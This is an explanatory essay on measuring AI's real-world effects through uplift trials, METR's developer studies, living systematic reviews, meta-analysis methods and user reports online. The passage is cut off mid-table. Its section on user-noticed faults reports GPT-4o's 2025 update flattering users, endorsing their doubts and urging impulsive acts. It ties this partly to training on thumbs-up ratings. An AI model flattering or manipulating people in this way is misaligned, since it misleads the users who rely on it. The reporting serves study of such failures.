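The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but it is still possible that there was none.

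The trial gives much firmer evidence that beginners mostly failed, with or without AI. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both forecasts were too high. A policymaker who had feared that a chatbot would turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker within two months had good reason to worry less about the models of mid-2025.

Hong and colleagues also did well at keeping participants in the group without AI from using it. Such use undermines many similar studies, because people can easily open a chatbot at home or on their phones. Active Site supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI services on the network and ended access outside study hours. In an exit survey, only four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

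However, the trial could not keep the AI models fixed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while it was running, and the team gave the AI group access to both. This made the experiment more realistic, but it means the result cannot be attributed to any one model. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session and five days after OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT.

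### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, describes what it took in a post for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. A developer usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like this.

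Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether benchmarks can be trusted. Developers would still test each new model with benchmarks and would not have to wait for a trial before releasing it. If a trial found that people gained more from AI than the benchmarks suggested, that would be a reason to read later benchmark scores more cautiously. The plan depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once a model's weights are public.

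This division of labour is sensible because it relies on trials only for what they can deliver. But one trial gives a single comparison between benchmark scores and human results. Researchers would need several trials with models of different strength to learn how the two are related, and at two a year that would take some time. Each trial would also have to be big enough to give a clear answer. Repeating the Active Site trial every six months would do little to confirm or correct any benchmark if each result had an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

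Money may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Righetti notes that a leading biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $2.9 million, and that models often master benchmarks within months. He considers skilled staff the real bottleneck, especially people who can organise a trial. He also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy once participants are in place. That is true if the aim is to give the same group more models to choose from, but measuring how much each model helps requires a separate arm for each one, and recruiting 320 people per arm is not cheap.

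In a footnote, Righetti mentions a "continuous" trial for periods when constant evidence is needed, with new participants joining as new models come out. This would amount to a platform trial, which would save a team from building a laboratory and hiring staff each time. The team would have to compare participants using each new model with control participants who joined in the same period.

He adds that trials can underestimate danger. Participants may not learn to use a model well in eight weeks, and other companies may later build tools that make it more useful. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify the problem. He therefore wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop.

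### Developers who would not work without AI

METR has also run its own trials with programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had sped them up, and on average they overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

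METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the design because too many developers refused to work without AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
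|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The larger problem is that the developers and tasks in the trial were no longer typical (METR, 2026). Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

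Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI halves the total time, from 80 hours to 40. But if the developer keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, AI seems to cut the time by only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. Several other problems have the same effect. For example, some developers did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, including one who finished none of them, and the abandoned tasks were probably the slow ones. Other problems make the results harder to interpret. Developers said that AI led them to attempt different kinds of work and that the quality of their code differed between conditions, so an hour saved might not mean more valuable work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,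 which probably put off some developers and makes it harder to tell how much of the refusal was due to AI.

The trial is thus weak evidence on the size of the speed-up, though METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The first trial's headline finding, that AI slows programmers down, would have been a poor guide by then.

METR set out six ways to continue:

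| Option | What it would improve | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More developers might accept working without AI | Slow effects stay out of sight |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers cannot hold back tasks | One task may not represent real work |
| Each developer works entirely with or without AI | Developers have less reason to choose tasks by condition | More may refuse to join, and the trial has less power |
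| Records of real work | No one has to give up AI | AI users may differ from other developers |
| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | People judge their own speed badly |
| Automated tests of AI agents | No participants needed | They do not measure how people work with AI |

### Comparing models instead of removing AI

By November 2026, METR had tried at least two of these options. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Some of this is probably exaggeration. Of the seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or higher, two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group,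 possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

The survey report warns that randomized trials may become more expensive as AI improves. Researchers must pay people to do tasks by hand, and longer tasks cost more.

The newest trial avoids this problem because every participant gets AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.) They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more recent Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

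Developers have no reason to avoid the trial, since nobody has to work without AI, and they cannot withhold the tasks that suit AI best, since everyone does the same one. Each person works for only a day, so the trial can be repeated quickly when the next model appears. But it measures only how much better one model is than another, not the uplift over having no AI. Multiplying the results of successive trials could give an estimate of that uplift, but each trial would add its own error, and the first would still need a group without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

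Companies could get a similar comparison from their own product launches. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion from their interviews that researchers make more use of phased roll-outs, in which some users receive a new version before others. If a developer randomized who received it first, as UW Health did with its clinicians, the users still waiting would form a control group at almost no cost. They would keep the old version, so nobody would lose access to AI.

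Studies without random assignment can produce evidence just as quickly, but it is harder to interpret. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal data and surveys, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but it had no comparison group to show how fast Anthropic would have moved without that assistance.

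Outsiders cannot fill that gap themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

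## Living systematic reviews

People who make decisions about AI rarely want the result of just one trial. A systematic review combines the evidence from many trials, but only up to its last search. In a living systematic review, the reviewers keep searching and publish new versions. The method comes from medicine, where some teams have kept their reviews going for years and many others have stopped after one version.

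### From first search to retirement

In *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), Elliott, Turner and colleagues proposed the idea because ordinary reviews were already out of date when published and became more so over time. More than a year commonly passed between the last search and publication. In research on brain and spinal injuries, the median time between a study's publication and its inclusion in a review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. They also cited a 2007 analysis by Shojania and colleagues, which found that within two years, 23% of reviews that had not been updated lacked evidence that would substantially change their conclusions.

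Other figures are less alarming. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews that Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers, published in 2010. Only eight of the 204 updates that combined results on a main outcome changed the conclusion. But a review of chatbots probably goes out of date faster than one of medical treatments.

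The procedure has seven steps. Some of the examples come from *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, the protocol for a living review of a psychological treatment.

1. The team saves its search and reruns it on a schedule, every three months in the social anxiety review.
2. Reviewers screen the results by reading titles and abstracts, then read the promising papers in full.
3. They extract each study's design and numbers into a common table. For AI studies, the table should include the model version and test configuration.
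4. They assess how far flaws in each study could have biased its result.
5. They apply a rule for when to update. The social anxiety team adds new evidence if it could substantially change the overall findings.
6. They publish a dated version. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a new search date alone needs no review, a minor addition needs only an editor's approval, and a changed conclusion needs fast peer review.
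7. They retire the review when the evidence is conclusive, the question no longer matters, no new studies are likely or the money runs out. These triggers appear in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting checklist.

### How often authors update living reviews

Many teams never publish a second version. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 in June 2023. Review teams had never updated 13 of them, had updated eight once and had updated the other four at least twice. Six reviews gave a fixed update schedule, but only one kept to it. For 16 reviews of treatment or prevention, De Silva and colleagues found 119 missing trials that seemed eligible, about as many as the review teams had already dealt with.

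The authors blamed lost funding, fading commitment and slow editing. Of the 19 versions they submitted before October 2021, Cochrane published 18 within three months, but it published none of the next 13 that quickly. One author said that nearly every living review was "just a review that's updated here and there".

Still, living reviews are updated sooner than ordinary ones. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that 63% of Cochrane's reviews of treatments had no update and the others took a median of 57 months to get one. The COVID-19 reviews that had updates typically took about 13 months. Part of that gap is inevitable, since none of the COVID-19 reviews was much more than three years old.

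Readers often can't tell whether a team has abandoned a living review or has found nothing new to add. Akl, El Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, examined 76 living reviews from all publishers. Of the 19 with a planned interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the 76 carried a retirement notice.

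Living reviews may be following standards more closely, though the evidence is thin. *Compliance with existing standards*, by Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues, found that 6 of 46 living reviews followed all of Cochrane's guidance on conducting them. In a small sample from 2025 and early 2026, 4 of 10 did.

A well-supported team can keep updating a living review. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, expanding it from 44 studies to 924 randomized trials (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026, *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*).

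### A two-year interval for chatbots

*Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* (Johnson, Duin and colleagues, 2026) began a living review of chatbots in the care of older people. Its search covered studies up to 1 May 2025, and it was published 316 days later, on 13 March 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and removed both from ChatGPT.

The reviewers found nine studies, each with 8 to 28 participants. Six used a version of GPT-3.5 and one used GPT-4. One gave no version, and another named "ChatGPT 3.0", which matches no OpenAI release.

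Johnson and colleagues plan to search again after two years. If they search in March 2028 and need another 316 days to publish, the next version will appear in early 2029. Until then, the newest evidence in the review will date from spring 2025. At the 2025 pace in Segreto's count, leading developers could release about 48 more flagship models during the two-year wait.

They want to wait partly because later studies are more likely to go beyond small pilots. This makes sense for their main conclusion, that nobody has yet tested how well these chatbots work in routine care. A completed trial could make that conclusion false, but a new model would not. They also say that two years fits the pace of product development, but that is hard to reconcile with the release dates. Cochrane expected authors to update ordinary reviews roughly every two years, according to *Sequential methods for random-effects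 meta-analysis* (Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds, 2010).

The team could search more often without rewriting the review each time. Its first search covered more than seven years and returned 1,228 unique records, so a search every three months should be manageable. Its rules for a major revision cover new evidence, new methods and the needs of decision-makers, but not changes in the models. The team could usefully add a dated notice when patients can no longer use most of the tested models.

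### False positives from repeated updates

Many reviews include a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of several studies. Testing the combined result again after each update raises the risk of a false positive, just as repeated checks during a trial do. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the risk grows when researchers repeatedly test accumulating data and no real effect exists:

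| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive if each test uses the 5% level | Level per test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The figure here is lower because each test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

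Pocock's correction uses the stricter level in the last column for every test. He applied it to a cancer trial with five planned analyses. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have counted as significant in a single test but was above the corrected level of 0.0158. Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

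Researchers using this method must decide in advance how many tests they will run, which is hard for a review with no planned end. Higgins and colleagues instead set a target for the total amount of information and demand much stronger evidence early on than near the target. *Major mistakes or errors in the use of trial sequential analysis* explains that trial sequential analysis, a common method for reviews, also starts from a required amount of information.

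ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, describe a method that needs neither a target nor a final update. They widen the confidence interval enough to stay valid however often anyone updates it. A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and theirs extends about three. In seven trials of whether a tuberculosis vaccine protected health workers from COVID-19, the estimated infection rate with the vaccine was 0.98 times the rate without it. The standard error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.084:

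- normal interval: exp(ln 0.98 ± 1.96 × 0.084) = 0.83 to 1.16
- ALL-IN interval: exp(ln 0.98 ± 3.037 × 0.084) = 0.76 to 1.27

Narrowing the second interval to the width of the first would take about 2.4 times as much data. Ter Schure and colleagues reply that a team can stop as soon as the answer is clear, so on average it does not need many more participants. In the vaccine project, they could rule out a clinically relevant benefit by the end of 2020, before any of the trials had finished.

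Their method also handles what they call accumulation bias, which arises when early results determine which studies exist. If a false alarm about a chatbot leads to five follow-up studies while a reassuring result leads to none, a review is more likely to exist where the first result was a false alarm. The ordinary interval is then too narrow, even though nobody has hidden any data.

Not every living review needs a correction. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* quotes Simmonds and colleagues, who think standard methods may be enough if the aim is only to present the best current evidence. They advise more caution when a decision depends on the result. Correcting also widens the intervals, which makes real harms harder to detect, so a regulator who fears missing a harm more than raising a false alarm might reasonably choose a weaker correction.

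### Averages across old and new models

A meta-analysis of AI studies can also go wrong by combining different models. Suppose five studies each put 200 questions to a chatbot. Four test an old model that fails 20% of the time, and one tests a new model that fails 5% of the time. The pooled failure rate is:

(4 × 40 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 17%

This average describes neither model. If a sixth study also tests the old model, the average rises to 17.5%, and the updated review appears to show that chatbots are getting worse. This could easily happen, because most newly published studies test models that already have successors.

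Reviewers usually handle differences between studies with a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true result varies from study to study and estimates both the average and the spread. Higgins and colleagues say readers should often look at the whole spread, for example through a predictive interval for the result of a new study. That would at least show readers that the studies behind the 17% figure differ widely. But the calculation assumes that past and future studies come from the same population, and the next study will probably test a newer model.

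The simplest solution is to analyse each model version separately. In the example, the old model's failure rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 23%. The new model's would be 5%, with an interval from about 3% to 9%, which is relatively wide because only one study tested it. Studies that identify the model only as "ChatGPT" should form their own group, since guessing the version could put them in the wrong group.

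If many versions have one or two studies each, reviewers can instead use meta-regression, which relates the failure rate to the release date. Suppose the old model came out in January 2024 and the new one in January 2026. A straight line through the log-odds of failure gives a rate of about 10% for a model from January 2025. Extending the line to future models is risky because a new model can be worse than its predecessor, as SecureBio found with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

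Either analysis can still mislead if researchers gave the new model easier questions or better tools. Studies that test both models on the same questions in the same configuration avoid this problem, so they deserve the most weight in claims about progress.

An average across models makes sense for estimating how often people currently get bad answers, but the weights should reflect how much each model is used, not how many studies cover it. If 90% of questions go to a new model that fails 5% of the time and 10% go to an old model that fails 20% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

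### Adding preprints

Preprints tend to test newer models than journal articles do, so a living review that excludes them will be further behind current models. Including them risks introducing errors that peer review would have caught.

*Incorporating Preprints in Systematic Reviews* (Tong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), itself a preprint, tests the effect of including preprints in reviews. It compares several ways of combining studies of two COVID-19 treatments, using preprints posted up to September 2020. The table gives the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it, so a figure below 1 favours the drug.

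| Evidence | Hydroxychloroquine (95% interval) | Corticosteroids (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers only | 1.49 (1.04 to 2.16) | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Published papers and all preprints | 1.37 (0.84 to 2.25) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22) |
| Preprints weighted by their chance of publication | 1.02 (0.67 to 1.54) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.30) |
| Weighted, then corrected for publication bias | 1.06 (0.62 to 1.80) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.27) |

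Adding all the preprints moved both estimates closer to the results of RECOVERY, which found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine and fewer deaths with dexamethasone, a corticosteroid. The published papers alone had suggested that hydroxychloroquine raised the risk of death by about half. But the intervals overlap heavily, and two drugs are too few to show that preprints generally improve a review.

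The weighting is harder to defend. Tong and colleagues estimated each preprint's chance of publication from features that included sample size, early downloads and citations, and how often other researchers cite its last author. They built the formula from 146 preprints, of which journals had published only 23. The only randomized trial among the corticosteroid preprints scored almost zero, though a reviewer would most want to keep that kind of study. Weighting also moved the corticosteroid estimate slightly away from RECOVERY's result. A review of AI studies would do better to assess each preprint's methods directly and publish the result with and without preprints.

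Preprints may also save less time than they seem to. Tong and colleagues say that the RECOVERY trial's dexamethasone preprint appeared 248 days before the journal article. That figure runs to the printed issue of February 2021, but the journal had put a preliminary report online in July 2020, within weeks of the preprint.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models could remove much of the work that causes teams to give up. Natarajan and colleagues summarise a 2025 test by Homiar and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to screen titles and abstracts for a living review. It kept every study that reviewers eventually included, and in simulations it cut the workload by 65% to 85%. It matched reviewers' first decisions less well, keeping between 58% and 100% of the records they had kept at that stage, but this matters less because reviewers later reject many of those records.

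Extraction errors are more worrying because a wrong number goes straight into the analysis. Khan and colleagues (2025; also reported by Natarajan and colleagues) had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extract the same data independently. The models agreed on 87% of items, and 94% of those answers were correct. When they disagreed, each model criticised the other's answer, which raised accuracy on those items to 76%.

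In a review with 1,000 items, those rates would give:

- 870 items on which the models agree, with about 52 errors
- 130 items on which they disagree, with about 31 errors

A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would therefore miss more than 60% of the errors. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the agreed answers, and every number that could change the conclusion.

Mitchell, Are and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence tools to automate data extraction for living evidence syntheses*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract estimates of COVID-19's incubation period from 94 papers. The model was always right when a paper stated the figures clearly, but could make up an answer when it did not. People took about seven times as long per paper as the program, excluding the pauses imposed by OpenAI's usage limits. Including those pauses, the program took 48 seconds per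 paper and a person took 79. AI papers often leave out the model version, so a program that has to fill in every column might make one up.

All of these tests used models that are now old. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but a team should measure the error rate on a sample of its own papers, and again whenever it switches models.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing to a living review of AI risks as a whole. Participants in the UK's AI Safety Summit commissioned it in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says that 96 experts wrote the first full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN.

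The Safety Report's experts choose the evidence themselves. They can cite work that has not been peer reviewed, and they judge sources by their originality, their impact and how openly the authors discuss methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. In a systematic review, the authors publish how they searched and their rules for including studies, so an outsider can repeat the search and find what they missed. Readers who suspect the Safety Report's experts of overlooking inconvenient studies can't check in this way. The experts also don't pool results into a single estimate, which would make little sense for a subject that ranges from cyberattacks to jobs.

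The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because so much changes in a year, the team published two shorter Key Updates in between, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. Living systematic reviews often work in a similar way. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* counted 279 publications from 76 living reviews, and half of those publications were partial updates.

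Expert selection suits a report this broad, because no team could systematically search all the research on AI risk every few months. But the experts could draw on living reviews of narrower questions. Whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology would be a good choice, because there are few trials and governments care about the answer.

### A consensus process at NeurIPS

Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but also wants a process that helps researchers reach agreement. A synthesis only summarizes what they have found and where they already agree. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS should run the process because no other conference has as much standing among AI researchers.

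The model for these reviews is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms for how likely something is and describe the competing views. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

For NeurIPS, Bommasani suggests three cheap trials:

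- a permanent working group that meets through the year and presents its conclusions at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey expert opinion or analyse conflicting evidence
- public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

A living systematic review could assess which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on what those methods are. This is a sensible first topic because agreement on what makes a test valid should last longer than agreement on how well current models score.

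The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, which would be too slow for AI. Even an annual statement from NeurIPS could miss several generations of models. Surveys would be faster and would also show how many researchers disagree.

Independence would be harder to secure. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and many attendees work for them. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. But those rules work by having a reviewer with a conflict step aside from one paper, and a large share of the field has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. The working group would at least need to publish its members' funding and any dissenting opinions.

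Reviewers who seek agreement can also neglect extreme possibilities. Critics of the IPCC say it has favoured outcomes that scientists can estimate numerically, because those are easier to agree on. Bommasani accepts that this could be a problem for AI too, since experts disagree most about extreme risks.

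## Practitioner reports on social media and forums

A living review can only combine existing studies. People who use AI at work often notice a problem before anyone has studied it, and they can post about it the same day. A programmer may notice that a coding tool has started to forget instructions, a teacher may see that a tutoring chatbot now gives pupils the answers, or a doctor may find that a note-taking tool leaves out diagnoses. Security testers, who attack models to find their weak points, also post the tricks that got past the safeguards.

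People online notice problems, criticise new studies within days, and pass findings on to others who may act on them. Each activity can produce different errors. A user may correctly notice that a chatbot has got worse but misidentify the cause, and a critic who finds a real flaw in one study may still summarise the next one badly.

### Faults that users noticed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that made the model far too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had reached everyone by Friday the 25th. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

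OpenAI's tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

User feedback probably also contributed to the fault. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A rating covers a single answer, in which a little flattery may be pleasant, but someone who writes a post has often seen many answers and can describe the pattern. A developer that counts ratings without reading complaints could therefore miss the problem or make it worse.

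On 30 April, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that several journalists had already contacted him about the story, and he called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI published a much fuller account two days later.

Anthropic took longer to confirm what its users were reporting in the summer of 2025. The dates come from two Anthropic sources, *A postmortem of three recent issues* and the status notices *Model output quality* (2025).

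| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error starts sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Users begin to report worse answers |
| 25 August | Another fault makes some models insert stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code |
| 26 August | A software change exposes a fault that sometimes makes a model overlook the likeliest next word |
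| 29 August | A routine change sends many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 to 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and begins reversing the other changes |
| 9 September | It acknowledges two faults and thanks users for detailed reports |
| 17 September | It publishes a full explanation |

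All ChatGPT users had received the flattering version of GPT-4o within two days. The Claude faults affected users less evenly. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The system then tended to keep sending their messages there, so some users had severe, repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

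Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand. Outsiders cannot verify the causes it gave, but it had little to gain from inventing three faults of its own.

Similar complaints about Claude Code appeared in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes that hurt quality. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

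At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the problem. The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models directly, worked normally throughout, so a researcher who tested the same model that way would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that users were imagining the problem. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic later credited users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

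Posts can also reveal changes that build over months. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist or companion began increasing soon after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. The researchers ran a monitoring method through the old posts in date order, using a statistical test designed for repeated checks. It could have raised an alert in October 2024, about six months before the flattery episode made the subject news. However, the researchers already knew about the trend, so the method has not yet been shown to detect one that nobody expects.

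### The dispute over GPT-4

By July 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting quality to save money. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime, and the June version did far worse on it.

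All 500 numbers in the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was really checking the numbers. The critics could show this quickly because Chen and colleagues had shared their data.

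By October, Chen and colleagues had added 500 composite numbers to the test. Their revised results give these shares of correct answers for GPT-4:

| Numbers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Testing only primes makes the June version look much worse than the March version, while testing only composites makes it look much better. The June version called almost every number composite, which is right about half the time on this mixture. The March version's 84% is weaker evidence of real ability than it looks, because many composite numbers are easy to spot by being even or ending in 5. The critics had used only harder composites, with no factor below 30, and the March version called nearly all of them prime.

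Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The critics said that the June version had started adding other text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

The paper showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that the model had lost an ability. It gave no evidence that OpenAI had lowered quality on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that the team was not suggesting it. The users may still have had a point, because prompts that worked in March could fail in June. OpenAI accepted that performance on some tasks might have got worse, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A varied set of questions, chosen in advance and repeated on each version, would have been a better test than 500 prime numbers.

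### Why a count of posts is not a rate

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and seriously harms one in a million of them, or 1,000 people. If one victim in ten posts about it, there will be 100 genuine first-hand accounts online, which will look like a widespread problem. Now suppose a specialist medical tool has 5,000 users and seriously harms one in a hundred of them, or 50 people. That would produce perhaps five posts, although the risk to each user is 10,000 times as high.

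To estimate from posts how common a problem is, researchers need to know how many people use the product and what share of those with the problem post about it. Developers know how many people use their products but seldom publish the figures in enough detail. Nobody knows what share of affected users post, and it varies with the subject. In the week after GPT-5's launch, at least 30.5% of the complaints about it that Dai and colleagues identified involved emotional support or attachment, though they cite an estimate that such uses make up about 2% of all use. They see the gap as evidence of how much the change mattered to these users. That is plausible, but researchers cannot tell from the posts what share of these users were upset.

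A falling count can be just as misleading. Posts about programming became rarer on the forum over three years. Dai and colleagues suggest this happened because using ChatGPT to write code had become routine, or because programmers had moved to specialist forums.

Overall sentiment online is also a poor indicator of faults in a model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,063 Reddit posts about AI products and found that 38% were negative and 20% positive. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. Claude's faults of August and September 2025 occurred during that period, so opinion of a company can improve over the long run even while many of its users are getting bad answers.

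### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they receive reports of side effects without reliable figures for how many people took each drug. One of their tools is the reporting odds ratio, which compares reports about one drug with reports about all the others. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* gives the standard formula. Here it is applied to invented reports about chatbots:

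| | Reports of dangerous advice about medicines | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | A = 40 | B = 960 |
| All other chatbots | C = 60 | D = 5,940 |

ratio = (A × D) ÷ (B × C) = (40 × 5,940) ÷ (960 × 60) ≈ 4.1

95% interval = exp(ln 4.125 ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/60 + 1/5,940)) ≈ 2.7 to 6.2

Drug-safety researchers usually treat the result as a signal if the whole interval lies above 1, as it does here. The odds that a report about X concerns medicines are about four times the odds for other chatbots. This is a good reason to investigate X, but it does not mean that X's users face four times the risk, since a larger share of them may ask about medicines.

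*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the ratio cannot establish how common a harm is or what caused it. The article also cites a review of 100 published drug studies, which found that many overstate their results despite these limits.

The ratio is also easy to distort. Starting from the same table, each of these events would change it without any change in how X behaves:

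| Event | Ratio |
|---|---|
| A news story prompts 40 more people to report old cases involving X | 8.3 |
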